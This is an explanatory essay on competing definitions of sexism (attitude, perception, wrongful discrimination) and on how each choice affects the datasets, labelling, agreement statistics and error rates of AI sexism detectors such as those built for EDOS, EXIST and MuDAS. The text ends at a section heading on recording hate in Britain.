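# Sexism as perception or as social structure, and what each definition makes an AI label as sexist

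## What a sexism detector is and where a definition enters it

Sexism is prejudice or discrimination on the basis of sex or gender, and it mostly affects women. A sexism detector is a program that takes a post, an image or a video and returns "sexist" or "not sexist", or a probability that somebody turns into one of those labels by choosing a cut-off. EXIST, a yearly competition in which research teams build such detectors, covered only text in its early editions and only memes and short videos in 2026.

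Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, list content moderation, monitoring and research as the main uses. The scale is easiest to see in a broader tool, Perspective API, a free service from a Google subsidiary that scores text for "toxicity". At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They also found 50 papers that used it to measure online discourse, 29 that used it to filter training data for language models and 61 that used it to evaluate such models. (The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

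Model developers also train their own filters, and the training data for these can include sexism labels. *Apertus* (2025) describes a language model whose developers removed the 5% of web documents in each language that scored highest for toxicity. The Chinese filter was trained partly on *SWSR* (2021), a dataset of sexist comments from the platform Sina Weibo. A few labellers' judgements about Weibo comments therefore helped determine which Chinese documents were excluded from the model's training data. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a similar filter, with a separate score for gender and sexuality bias that covers sexism.

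All of these people need to know what the word means, and no definition commands general agreement. Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024), in *Divided by discipline?*, reviewed 48 studies and found no consensus across disciplines; many detection studies fit the definition to their own aims. The candidates fall into roughly three families:

- On an attitude-based definition, sexism is a prejudice that a person holds, or an act that comes from one.
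- On a perception-based definition, something is sexist if the people it affects, or those who observe it, judge it so.
- On a structural definition, sexism is a pattern of institutions, norms and resources that disadvantages one sex, whatever anyone intends or notices.

Working definitions often combine attitudes and effects. The Council of Europe's 2019 resolution, which appears in StopVAW's *Council of Europe* (2019), covers acts that are based on the idea that people are inferior because of their sex and that have a harmful "purpose or effect". That idea is an attitude, but the definition doesn't require anyone to intend the harm.

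### How builders make a detector

To make a sexism detector, builders collect texts and write guidelines containing the definition, categories and examples that labellers must follow. They recruit labellers, usually several per text, and merge their answers into one reference label for each text. They then train a model on most of the labelled texts, run it on the rest, called the test set, and count how often its output matches the reference labels.

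A model trained in this way never receives the definition. It infers a boundary from the labels, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains for safety classifiers in general. Alternatively, builders can prompt a language model with both the written definition and the text, which lets them change the definition without retraining. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better. Builders who prompt a model also generally score its answers against human labels, so the evaluation still depends on the labellers' judgement.

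A definition enters this process at five points, but people write it down at only one of them. The sentence "Her place is in the home" contains no slur or threat, and a speaker could mean it kindly.

### Which texts enter the sample

Kirk and colleagues cite an estimate that abuse may make up as little as 0.1% to 1% of what people post, and sexism is only part of that. A random sample of posts would contain almost no sexism for labellers to find, so builders search for it instead, which requires some prior idea of what it looks like.

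For EDOS, a dataset of 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab, Kirk and colleagues selected comments using six methods. One picked comments with a sexist keyword, another also required a topical word such as "she" or "girl", and others used scores from Perspective or an earlier sexism classifier. "Her place is in the home" would fail the keyword searches. It might still be selected through the classifier scores, because the team drew comments from every band of scores, including the low ones, but its chances look modest. For EXIST, Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (*Overview of EXIST 2025*, 2025) searched for tweets using expressions that people commonly use to belittle women's role in society, balanced with more neutral ones. A search of that kind is much more likely to find the sentence.

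A definition of sexism sometimes helps determine which comments labellers see. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) presents MuDAS, a set of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. The researchers gave a language model a short definition of sexism and had it screen 77,603 comments. It flagged 16.8% of them, and the researchers oversampled the flagged comments so that they made up 41.9% of what the labellers saw.

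### What the guidelines contain

EDOS defines sexist content as "any abuse, implicit or explicit" that targets women because of their gender. A labeller who had only that definition might well mark the example sentence as not sexist, since it is hard to call it abuse. The sentence does fit one of EDOS's detailed categories, which covers "immutable gender differences and gender stereotypes". But the labeller still has to decide whether "her" stands for women or for one particular woman, a distinction that EDOS's labellers found difficult in general. EXIST's guidelines leave less to decide, because their category "stereotyping and dominance" covers the idea that women are better suited to being mothers, wives or family caregivers.

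Suppose a woman posts: "My father said my sister's place is in the home. I was furious." EXIST labels content that describes or criticises sexism as YES, and classifies the author's intention in a separate step. The MuDAS guidelines classify criticism of discrimination, and a woman's own account of mistreatment, as not sexist. The two projects would give her post opposite labels even if every labeller followed the guidelines correctly.

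The guidelines can also differ from the definition that the builders publish. Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that its labelling scheme required only one of these two conditions. The model learned from the labels, so in practice it applied the looser definition.

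### Who does the labelling

EDOS's 19 labellers were all women living in the UK, and the team trained them to apply the guidelines rather than their own views. MuDAS has three labellers for each dialect, two men and a woman, all born and living in that dialect's country.

People differ widely in how much they label as sexist. Among 348 people who labelled English tweets for EXIST, the share of tweets each person called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93%, according to *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026). That range probably overstates the difference between people, because each person saw only about 57 tweets and different groups of six saw different ones. The Moroccan part of MuDAS allows a cleaner comparison because the same three people read the same 2,325 comments. Their rates still ranged from 33.2% to 55.3%, a gap of more than 500 comments.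 The label for a comment such as "Her place is in the home" could easily depend on which of them reads it.

Researchers usually sum up such differences in a single number. Raw agreement flatters the labellers, since two people who answered at random would often coincide. Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

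Kappa equals 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It can be calculated from the figures Bazaid and Zubiaga give for MuDAS. Each comment had three labellers, which makes three pairs. All three labellers agreed on 65.9% of comments, so all three pairs match; on the other 34.1% they split two to one, so one pair in three matches. Observed agreement is therefore 0.659 + 0.341/3, or about 0.773. About 41.7% of all votes were "sexist", so two people voting at random at that rate would agree with probability 0.417² + 0.583², or about 0.514. Kappa is therefore (0.773 − 0.514)/(1 − 0.514), or about 0.53, which is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

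Memes seem to be harder. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.282 for EXIST's memes, each labelled by six people. Kappa measures only whether labellers agree with one another, so labellers who all misread the guidelines in the same way would still score 1.

### How builders resolve disagreement

If three people label the example sentence and two of them answer "sexist", MuDAS follows the majority and labels it sexist. EDOS sends any vote that isn't unanimous to experts, who could decide either way. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) uses the minority vote as the final label, on the grounds that majority voting can hide less common readings, so the third person's answer would stand. EXIST has six people label each tweet or meme and requires more than three to agree, and it leaves evenly split items out of the ordinary scoring. Builders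 can also avoid choosing a single label by keeping the share of "sexist" votes (a soft label) or each labeller's own answers (perspectivism).

The rule matters because close votes are common. By the MuDAS vote counts, about 43% of the comments with a "sexist" majority label got there by two votes to one, and nothing in the final label distinguishes them from the unanimous ones. Stereotypes look especially prone to this. For the EDOS test texts in the stereotype category, *Explaining Matters* (2025) reports full agreement among labellers on only 7.6%. (That count must concern the detailed categories, since it also records cases of full disagreement, and three people cannot all differ on a yes-or-no question.)

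### What counts as an error

The reference labels determine what counts as a mistake. A false positive is a text that the detector flags but whose reference label is "not sexist". A false negative is a text that the detector doesn't flag but whose label is "sexist". Precision is the share of flagged texts labelled "sexist", and recall is the share of texts labelled "sexist" that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

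The EDOS test set has 970 sexist texts and 3,030 others. Here are two invented detectors run on a set of that size:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist, flagged | 750 | 873 |
| Sexist, passed (false negatives) | 220 | 97 |
| Not sexist, flagged (false positives) | 250 | 450 |
| Not sexist, passed | 2,780 | 2,580 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

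The F1 scores match, but Detector B wrongly flags 200 more texts and misses 123 fewer. Many papers instead report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "sexist" and the F1 for "not sexist", so that a program can't score well by always answering "not sexist". Such a program would be right on 76% of the EDOS test set, but its macro-F1 would be 0.43. The best team in the EDOS competition reached 0.87.

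Changing the definition of sexism can change Detector A's scores even if its output stays the same. The EDOS test set contains 119 texts in the stereotype category, where "Her place is in the home" would most naturally go. If Detector A flagged all 119 and a new team decides that a stereotype without open hostility is not sexism, those correct answers become false positives. Precision then drops from 0.75 to 0.63 and F1 from 0.76 to 0.68.

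The reference labels can also be wrong by the builders' own definition. Kirk and colleagues reread 100 test texts that the ten best systems had all labelled differently from the reference, and concluded that the reference label was wrong in 24 of them.

Real detectors show the same trade-off as A and B. On MuDAS, Bazaid and Zubiaga compared GPT-5.6 Terra, a general language model prompted with the labellers' definition, with smaller Arabic models trained on the labels. Macro-F1 was 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.77 for the better of the trained models. But false positives made up 71–86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, against 42–58% for the trained models. A single coder sorted some of the errors by type. Of 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and the trained models got right, 35 were religious or modesty advice to women, and all three labellers had labelled 23 of those 35 as not sexist.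 Of 73 sexist comments that the trained models missed and GPT-5.6 Terra caught, 20 prescribed roles for women or praised them for keeping to such roles. A site that used the trained models would therefore be more likely to leave up a comment like "Her place is in the home" than one that used GPT-5.6 Terra.

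## Defining sexism by attitudes and acts

The dictionary definition of sexism, "prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination" on the basis of sex, covers both what a person feels or believes and what a person does, and either can occur without the other. One manager thinks women make bad engineers but hires them fairly because the law requires it. Another has no views about women but turns them down because a client prefers men. Both are sexist under this definition, since it requires only prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination, not all three. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly wanted a narrower definition, and they disagree about which manager is the central case of sexism.

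Pauline Leet, who worked at an American college, probably coined "sexist" in 1965. She used it for people who, like racists, judge someone's worth by something irrelevant. Theorists of sexism have kept borrowing from work on racism, though it doesn't always apply well to sexism.

### Hostile and benevolent attitudes

Psychologists long treated prejudice as dislike. Glick, Fiske and colleagues (2000) point out in *Beyond Prejudice as Simple Antipathy* that this definition fits prejudice against women poorly. Both men and women tend to describe women more warmly than they describe men, yet women earn less and hold few of the most powerful jobs.

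In *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (1996), Glick and Fiske proposed that sexism consists of two attitudes, hostile and benevolent. Hostile sexism is openly negative, such as the belief that women want to control men or complain without cause. Benevolent sexism sounds favourable but casts women as dependent on men. They theorised that men's power over women produces the hostility, and that men's reliance on women for intimacy, children and housework produces the benevolence.

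The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory is a questionnaire of 22 statements, eleven about hostile sexism and eleven about benevolent sexism. "Women are too easily offended" belongs to the hostile scale and "Women should be cherished and protected by men" to the benevolent one. Respondents rate each statement from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Researchers average the answers on each scale separately, so a person can score high on one and low on the other. The scoring instructions set no threshold above which a person counts as sexist.

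The best-known sexism questionnaire has no direct match for "Her place is in the home", because none of its 22 statements says that women belong at home. One of its hostile statements is that most women interpret innocent remarks or acts as sexist. Anyone who defines sexism narrowly has a reason to agree, so the hostile score partly reflects the respondent's own definition of sexism.

The benevolent scale seems to measure favourable attitudes towards women. In 12 countries, Glick and colleagues asked people to list the traits they associated with women and rate each from −3 (extremely negative) to 3 (extremely positive). After the researchers adjusted each scale for the other, people with higher benevolent scores rated the traits more positively, and people with higher hostile scores rated them more negatively.

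Glick and colleagues argue that a warm attitude counts as sexism because benevolence rewards women who keep to a conventional role while hostility punishes those who leave it, so the two together help keep women subordinate. They say explicitly that the classification depends on this link with subordination. On their account, an affectionate belief is therefore sexist partly because of a fact about society, and they looked for evidence of that fact.

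### Average attitudes and inequality in 19 nations

More than 15,000 people in 19 countries filled in the inventory, with samples of about 250 to 1,600 per country. The researchers dropped six statements whose original negative wording had translated badly, which left eight on each scale. They compared each country's average scores with two United Nations indices. The Gender Empowerment Measure covers women's share of parliamentary seats, of managerial and professional jobs, and of earned income. The Gender-Related Development Index combines life expectancy, education and living standards, and its scores are lower where there are gaps between the sexes. For the second index, the researchers adjusted for each country's overall level of development.

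| Country average | Correlation with development index | Correlation with empowerment measure |
|---|---|---|
| Men's hostile sexism | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| Men's benevolent sexism | −0.40 | −0.43 |
| Women's hostile sexism | 0.03 | −0.38 |
| Women's benevolent sexism | −0.32 | −0.42 |

A negative number means that countries with higher sexism scores were less equal. Only the two figures for men's hostile sexism were statistically significant at the 5% level. The empowerment measure was available for just 18 countries, so its figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval around −0.43, for example, runs from about −0.75 to +0.05.

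Another weakness in the evidence on benevolence is that countries that averaged high on hostile sexism also averaged high on benevolent sexism. The correlation was 0.89 among both men and women, and Glick and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two statistically at the national level. Benevolent beliefs might contribute to inequality, or they might only accompany hostile ones. Most of the samples were also far from representative, and in 11 countries they consisted entirely of students. But random noise from poor sampling would normally weaken a correlation rather than create one, so doubts about sampling matter less than the overlap between the scales.

 

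Men outscored women on hostile sexism in all 19 countries, but women outscored men on benevolent sexism in Botswana, Cuba, Nigeria and South Africa. Glick and colleagues suspect that women value men's protection most where men are most hostile. Under an attitude-based definition, women can be sexist about women by holding either attitude.

Later studies had more data. *The global decline in sexism* (2025) pooled 1,097 samples from 81 countries and found that hostile sexism was still associated with national gender inequality, though less strongly in later samples. *Sexism and Gender Inequality Across 57 Societies* followed countries over time and found that sexism predicted increases in gender inequality. This makes it less likely that sexist attitudes merely reflect inequality, although a third factor could cause both.

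The 2025 analysis also found small declines in both attitudes over time. Under a purely attitude-based definition, this means sexism has declined, whether or not women's pay or share of parliamentary seats has improved.

### Denial that discrimination persists

Two other scales from the 1990s were designed to detect sexism in people who would never say that women are inferior. *Sexism and Racism* (Swim, Aikin and colleagues, 1995) distinguishes old-fashioned sexism from modern sexism. Old-fashioned sexism includes supporting traditional roles and treating the sexes differently, so the statement "Her place is in the home" is an example. Modern sexism means denying that discrimination continues, resenting women's demands and opposing policies meant to help them.

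EMERGE's *Modern Sexism*, an entry in an online catalogue of survey measures, reproduces all eight statements in the Modern Sexism Scale. One is "Discrimination against women is no longer a problem in the United States." Respondents answer on a seven-point scale, where 7 is the most sexist score. Strong agreement with that statement scores 7, while strong agreement that women often miss out on good jobs because of discrimination scores 1.

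In *Neosexism*, Tougas, Brown and colleagues (1995) propose a similar scale of eleven statements, mostly about policies to improve women's position. They define neosexism as a conflict between egalitarian values and leftover negative feelings toward women. Someone with this conflict can oppose affirmative action without admitting those feelings, perhaps even to themselves.

One objection to both scales is that they measure political or factual opinions. If discrimination against women had ended in some country, a person who said so would be right but would still score as a modern sexist. Someone might also oppose hiring preferences out of a general belief in individual effort.

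Campbell, Schellenberg and Senn (1997), in *Evaluating Measures of Contemporary Sexism*, gave both scales and a measure of individualistic values to 106 Canadian students. Neosexism scores correlated with those values at only 0.21, so individualism accounted for about 4% of the variation and was not the main explanation in this small sample. Higher scorers on both scales were less supportive of feminism and more negative about gay people, but a critic who thinks the scales measure conservatism would predict the same result, so this finding doesn't settle what the scales measure.

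The two scales also overlapped less than their descriptions suggest. Their correlation was 0.59, so they shared about 35% of their variation. Some people who count as sexist on one would not on the other.

All of these scales measure a person's attitudes by combining answers to many items. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer a scale's items, and Campbell and colleagues report values of 0.65 for modern sexism and 0.81 for neosexism. These figures imply that the average correlation between two items is only about 0.19 and 0.28, respectively, so agreement with one statement is weak evidence of the wider attitude. But builders who base their labelling guidelines on these scales ask labellers to judge single posts, often with nothing else from the same author.

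### Sexism as wrongful discrimination

One can also define sexism by what people do, regardless of their attitudes. In *The Second Sexism* (2012), the South African philosopher David Benatar defines it as wrongful discrimination on the basis of sex.

Benatar's argument depends on distinguishing disadvantage, discrimination and sexism. If men died younger purely for biological reasons, they would be disadvantaged, but nobody would have discriminated against them. Discrimination can also be justified, as when a clinic offers cervical screening only to people who have a cervix. Benatar defines sexism as treating people worse because of their sex without adequate justification. A state that conscripts only men exposes them to death and injury because of their sex, so he concludes that it is guilty of sexism against men unless it can justify the difference. He makes similar arguments about corporal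 punishment and child custody. He doesn't deny that women suffer sexism, and his argument doesn't require men to be worse off overall.

One reply is that such burdens come with being dominant. Marilyn Frye argued in her essay "Oppression" (1983) that men's discomforts in their role, such as having to hide their feelings, don't amount to oppression, because the role belongs to an arrangement that benefits men. Benatar answers that most men can lack power even if most powerful people are men. A conscript, for example, usually had no part in writing the draft law. Benatar seems right about the conscript, but his answer doesn't settle whether conscripting men and excluding women from office are wrongs of the same kind.

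Critics also reinterpret the examples, arguing that states keep women out of combat because they think women are weak, so the real victims of a male-only draft are women. Benatar answers that a belief that insults one sex can still harm the other, and that the harm from this one includes men's deaths. Others worry that attention to men will distract from the larger problem, but that is an objection to a political priority, and the definition could be correct even if they are right.

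The most direct reply to Benatar is that sexism requires social power, so men as a group can't be its victims. If so, he can stop using the word "sexism" and still object to an unjustified male-only draft, which is unjust whether or not it counts as sexist.

Attitude scales can also cover both sexes. In *The ambivalence toward men inventory*, Glick and Fiske measured hostile and benevolent attitudes toward men. In *Bad but Bold*, Glick, Fiske and colleagues found in 16 nations that these attitudes correlated positively with the corresponding attitudes toward women. Prejudice against men is evidently real and measurable, but it doesn't seem to be independent of prejudice against women.

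The choice of definition changes which posts a detector labels as sexist. A post saying that no man should be trusted with children could be labeled sexist under a symmetrical definition, but not under the EDOS definition, which covers only abuse that targets women.

Benatar's definition has its own drawback, because it depends heavily on the word "wrongful". Two people can agree on every fact about a male-only draft and still disagree about whether it is justified. Labellers using his definition would have to settle that moral question before labelling a post that defends the draft.

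### Sexism as ill will

Jorge Garcia's account of racism in "The Heart of Racism" (1996) is the model for a stricter attitude-based definition of sexism. Garcia defines racism by what people want and care about. Its central form is hatred or ill will toward people because of their race, but caring too little about them or failing to respect them also counts. An act is racist when such an attitude contributes to it, and an institution is racist when such attitudes shape how it operates, so bad effects on a racial group are not enough to make either one racist.

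The account is attractive when applied to sex because it explains why "sexist" is an accusation. People are open to blame for bearing others ill will or disregarding them, but usually not for making an honest mistake.

Tommie Shelby objected in "Is Racism in the 'Heart'?" (2002) that Garcia's account of racism neglects belief. Someone raised to believe a race is inferior may wish its members well and still help sustain their oppression. Garcia can answer that people often hold such beliefs because they already dislike or disregard the group, and that a belief held without dislike or disregard is false and harmful but not racist.

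Shelby's objection is stronger for sexism than for racism, because men and women commonly live together and feel affection for each other. The respondents who scored high on benevolent sexism described women favourably, so a definition that required hatred would miss them. Garcia's wider definition can include some of them because it also counts disrespect, but a labeller would then need a way to recognise disrespect in a person who is being kind.

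### A compliment and a height rule

Suppose a manager tells an employee, "You're such a natural mother. You'd be wasted in an office." He means it warmly, and he makes no decision about her job.

If sexism requires hatred, the remark isn't sexist. A defender of that definition would call it presumptuous and reserve "sexist" for people who wish women harm. Garcia's wider account makes the remark sexist if the manager gives too little weight to the woman's own view of how she should live. If he would drop the idea as soon as she disagreed, it probably isn't sexist. Benatar's definition also gives an uncertain answer, because it is unclear whether a remark alone amounts to discrimination. If the manager later passed her over for promotion for the same reason, Benatar's definition would clearly apply.

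Glick and Fiske can most easily call the remark sexist, because it praises a woman in a way that assigns her a domestic role. But they justify a similar verdict by the effect on the listener. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, they say that a man who tells a female colleague she looks "cute" may undermine her sense that others take her seriously, however good his intentions. His attitude is the same whether or not she minds.

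The second case is a former Alabama rule that required prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court noted that these limits together would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. Suppose nobody who wrote or applied the rule was prejudiced.

Attitude scales would not detect sexism here, since by assumption nobody involved would score high. On Garcia's account, the rule isn't sexist when officials adopt it in good faith. It could become sexist later if they learned whom it excluded, found that the job didn't require it, and kept it because they didn't care. Defenders think this is the right result because people can call the rule unfair and abolish it without accusing the officials of anything. The obvious objection is that a woman whom the rule excludes loses the same job whether or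 not the officials acted in good faith.

Whether Alabama's height and weight limits are sexist under Benatar's definition depends on how broadly we read "on the basis of sex". On a narrow reading they aren't, because they sort people by height and weight, and a man of five feet one fails too. A broad reading includes indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule burdens one sex far more without good reason. US employment law already recognized indirect discrimination. The Court ruled against the limits because the state hadn't shown that they were necessary for the job, and it didn't require proof that Alabama meant to exclude women.

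A labeller who saw only the sentence "Guards must be at least five feet two inches tall" would find no attitude or mention of women in it. To call it sexist, the labeller would need to know how height differs between men and women and whether guards need to be tall.

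## Defining sexism by what people perceive

Unlike the definitions so far, a perception-based definition can let the employee decide whether her manager's remark that she would be wasted in an office is sexist. If she takes it as a compliment, it isn't sexist. Other perception-based definitions leave the decision to her colleagues, or to people in general.

Under a perception-based definition, a man's remark to a mother is sexist if she perceives it as sexist. A weaker claim is that her judgement is good evidence of sexism. She has heard his tone, remembers what he said last month and may know whether he says such things to fathers. Hardly anyone would deny that this makes her worth listening to, but she could still be mistaken. The weaker claim treats her judgement like a patient's report that her wrist is broken, which an X-ray can disprove. The perception-based definition treats it like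 a report that the wrist hurts, which no X-ray can show to be mistaken.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can similarly ask whether people judge a remark sexist because it is sexist, or whether their judgement makes it sexist. In the first case, they are responding to something about the remark or its setting, which they might also overlook or imagine. In the second, they cannot overlook sexism, because a remark they don't judge sexist isn't sexist.

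In the 2018 US Open tennis final, the umpire penalised Serena Williams a game after she called him a thief, and she said that he had never taken a game from a man for saying that. Gomolzig's master's thesis on judgements of sexism uses the dispute as an example of how little people agree about what counts as sexist. If Williams's perception is treated as evidence, it is a good reason to compare how umpires treat men who say similar things, and the comparison could support her or not. Under a definition based on perception, that comparison matters only if it changes whether someone sees the penalty as sexist.

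The same choice arises with labels. Suppose five of six labellers call a post sexist. If perception is evidence of sexism, the sixth may have noticed something the others missed, and the builders can try to find out who is right. If perception is the criterion and the majority's perception counts, the post is sexist because most labellers perceive it that way, and a labeller can go wrong only by misreading the post or selecting the wrong label by accident.

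### What people notice when they keep a diary

In *Everyday Sexism* (2001), Swim, Hyers and colleagues asked American college students to record sexist incidents as they happened or at the end of each day, so the study did not rely on memories from months before. Women reported about one or two incidents a week that affected them, and men reported fewer. The incidents women reported were mostly stereotyping, demeaning comments and sexual objectification.

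A diary records only what its writer noticed, and keeping one may change what she notices. Becker and Swim (2011), in *Seeing the unseen*, tested for this change by randomly assigning 120 American students to keep one of two online diaries for a week. One diary listed 24 kinds of incident, without calling them sexist, and asked whether the student had experienced or witnessed them. Students rated each one from 1 (definitely not sexist) to 4 (definitely sexist). The other diary asked about everyday stress.

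Afterwards, students who had kept the sexism diary recalled an average of 6.3 sexist incidents from that week, and those who had kept the stress diary recalled 0.4. Since students were assigned their diaries at random, one group is very unlikely to have experienced fifteen times as much sexism as the other. Some of the difference presumably came from the list, which gave students examples of what to count. But in a second experiment, with 83 German students, a difference of about 7 incidents to 2 remained a week after the diaries ended.

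These figures are a problem for defining sexism by perception. If an incident is sexist only when somebody judges it so, the researchers increased the sexism in students' lives by handing out diaries. A more natural reading is that the diaries helped students see sexism that was already there, as the paper's title implies. The experiments don't prove this, because nobody counted the incidents independently, and some students may have started to see sexism in innocent remarks.

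Anyone who defines sexism by perception has to decide whose perception counts, because women and men sometimes rate incidents differently. In the American experiment, they reported similar numbers of incidents, though fewer than 60 people kept the sexism diary, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. But women rated the incidents as more sexist, with an average of 2.48, about midway between "might be sexist" and "probably sexist", against 1.93 for men. The German men and women gave similar ratings overall, but women rated the benevolent incidents as more sexist (2.22 against 1.68).

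Keeping the diary also changed some beliefs. American women who kept the sexism diary scored lower than other women on modern sexism, neosexism and benevolent sexism, but keeping it made little difference to men's scores. The women's lower modern sexism scores are unsurprising, since modern sexism consists largely of denying that discrimination persists, and they had just spent a week recording evidence of it. In the German study, participants also recorded what the target of each incident had probably felt, and men who kept this diary scored lower than the comparison group on modern sexism and neosexism. A third experiment, with 141 students, confirmed that men's beliefs could change when they both paid attention to sexism and felt empathy for its target.

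The students may have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. To address this, Becker and Swim sent the German students a petition three days later that appeared to come from an unrelated organisation and called for anti-sexism programmes in schools. Of the 42 students who had kept the sexism diary, 16 signed it, compared with 3 of the other 41.

### Why likeable people seem less sexist

People often don't call benevolent sexism sexist, even when asked about it directly. Barreto and Ellemers (2005), in *The burden of benevolent sexism*, told 235 men and women about a group said to hold either hostile or benevolent beliefs about women. Participants liked the benevolent group more, and so were less likely to regard it as sexist. Barreto and Ellemers think that people compare someone with their mental picture of a typical sexist, which a pleasant person doesn't fit. Rollero and Fedi (2012)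 also found that adults in the general population didn't recognise benevolent attitudes toward women as sexist.

These participants may have recognised what they were looking at and simply not shared the psychologists' definition, and on a perception-based definition they would be right. But the reason for their verdict is a problem for that definition. If liking someone makes people less willing to call that person's beliefs sexist, the remark about the natural mother could be sexist when an unpopular manager makes it but not when a charming one does, even if both meant the same thing and acted on it in the same way.

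People also consider what the speaker intended and whether anyone was harmed. *The Role of Intent and Harm in Judgments of Prejudice and Discrimination* (Swim, Scott and colleagues, 2003) reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to call an act discriminatory, and the person prejudiced, when the person had meant to discriminate. When the intent was unclear, participants saw a harmful act as more discriminatory, and therefore saw the person as more prejudiced. They were more cautious about calling the person prejudiced than about calling the act discriminatory.

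People who judged as targets gave more weight to harm than those who judged as observers. Labellers are mostly observers, because they usually read posts that strangers wrote to other strangers. If the same pattern holds for online posts, labellers will give less weight to harm than the woman who received the post would.

Bieselt's (2021) master's thesis on subtle sexism at work, *How People Define Sexism*, found that people perceived more sexism when they perceived more intent and more harm, and that participants who were more feminist perceived more sexism. These are correlations, so people might also infer bad intent because they have already decided that an act is sexist. Still, the findings suggest that people who judge a remark already have some idea of what sexism is, and that this idea differs from person to person.

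### Discrimination against women, but not against oneself

People affected by sexism often judge their own situation differently from that of their group. In the 1980s the psychologist Faye Crosby surveyed 182 men and 163 women of similar age, education, training and occupational level. The women earned significantly less than the men, and most of the women said that sex discrimination was a serious social problem. Yet Gilbert reports in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* that only 13 of them felt shortchanged along with other women.

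Crosby calls this the denial of personal disadvantage. Her survey can't show which women were mistaken, because some of them could have been paid fairly despite the average pay gap. But if discrimination caused the gap, it is hard to believe that 150 of 163 women had escaped discrimination.

She and her co-authors give a starker example, a dozen women who trained as engineers at Harvard during the Second World War. Harvard provided no restrooms for them, and more than 40 years later the women still didn't regard this as discrimination. If something is sexist only when the people affected judge it to be, the missing restrooms weren't sexist.

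Part of the explanation is that discrimination is hard to see one case at a time. A woman who earns less than the man at the next desk can usually think of another reason, such as his experience. In several experiments, researchers gave students figures on sex, performance and salary from an invented company that discriminated in all ten of its departments. Half saw all the figures in one table, and half saw the same figures one department at a time. Those with the table were much more likely to notice the discrimination. Crosby and her co-authors also suggest emotional reasons: people want to believe the world is fair, and they don't like to think badly of their colleagues.

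Taylor, Wright and Moghaddam found the same gap in 1990 among Haitian and South Asian women in Canada. When asked about discrimination based on race, culture, gender and being a newcomer, the women perceived more of it against their group than against themselves. The researchers left the cause open. The women might have denied discrimination against themselves or exaggerated what happened to others, or the gap may come from how people process information.

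Women can rate discrimination against women in general as more frequent than discrimination against themselves without being mistaken. In *Implicit Measures Reveal Evidence of Personal Discrimination* (Carney, Banaji and Krieger, 2009), 24 women at Harvard rated how often they faced sex discrimination, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). They averaged 2.42 for themselves and 3.13 for women in general. If each of 100 women has one such experience a year, each can truthfully say that it happens to her rarely and to women often. Postmes, Branscombe and colleagues (1999), in *Comparative processes in personal and group judgments*, also conclude that people use different standards of comparison for the two questions. For example, a woman might compare herself with other women, but compare women as a group with men.

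Carney and colleagues favour an explanation closer to denial. They gave the same women a timed sorting task, which measures how quickly people pair words such as "me" with words such as "victim". The gap between self and group was much smaller on this task, so the researchers infer that women do connect themselves with discrimination but don't report it. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the task measures associations, which may not be beliefs. A woman could be quick to pair "me" with "victim" just because she knows that women are often victims and that she is a woman.

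The different-standards explanation seems to me more likely for ratings of frequency, and denial more likely for Crosby's pay comparisons. Either way, a researcher who measures sexism only by perception will find more of it by asking women about women in general than by asking each woman about herself.

### The victim and the reasonable person

Courts also have to decide how much a complainant's perception should count. Teresa Harris was a manager at Forklift Systems, an equipment rental company. Its president, Charles Hardy, told her in front of other employees, "You're a woman, what do you know", and suggested that they go to a Holiday Inn to negotiate her raise. He asked women on the staff to take coins from his front trouser pocket. When Harris complained, he said he had been joking, apologised and promised to stop. He started again within weeks, and she left and sued. The trial court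 found that his comments would offend a reasonable woman, but rejected her claim because they weren't bad enough to seriously affect her psychological well-being.

In *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision. It held that a worker doesn't have to show psychological injury, but she must perceive the workplace as hostile or abusive, and a reasonable person would have to find it so too. A woman who didn't find Hardy's remarks abusive would have no claim, however bad they were, and neither would a woman who found a trivial remark unbearable.

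This makes perception part of the test for one legal wrong, but not for sexism. The Court required the victim to perceive the conduct as abusive because otherwise it hasn't changed her conditions of employment, which the statute protects. Hardy's remarks could still be sexist even if the victim had laughed at them. Both conditions also concern hostility or abuse, and the worker must separately show that she faced it because of her sex.

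The reasonable person is hypothetical, so judges and juries don't survey anyone. They look at how frequent and severe the conduct was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and whether it interfered with work. Justice Scalia complained that this left "virtually unguided juries" to decide what was abusive, though he joined the decision because he knew of no better test. It may also matter whether the standard is a reasonable woman, as the trial court wrote, or a reasonable person, as the Supreme Court wrote, because in Becker and Swim's American experiment women found everyday incidents more sexist than men did.

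### Recording hate by perception in Britain

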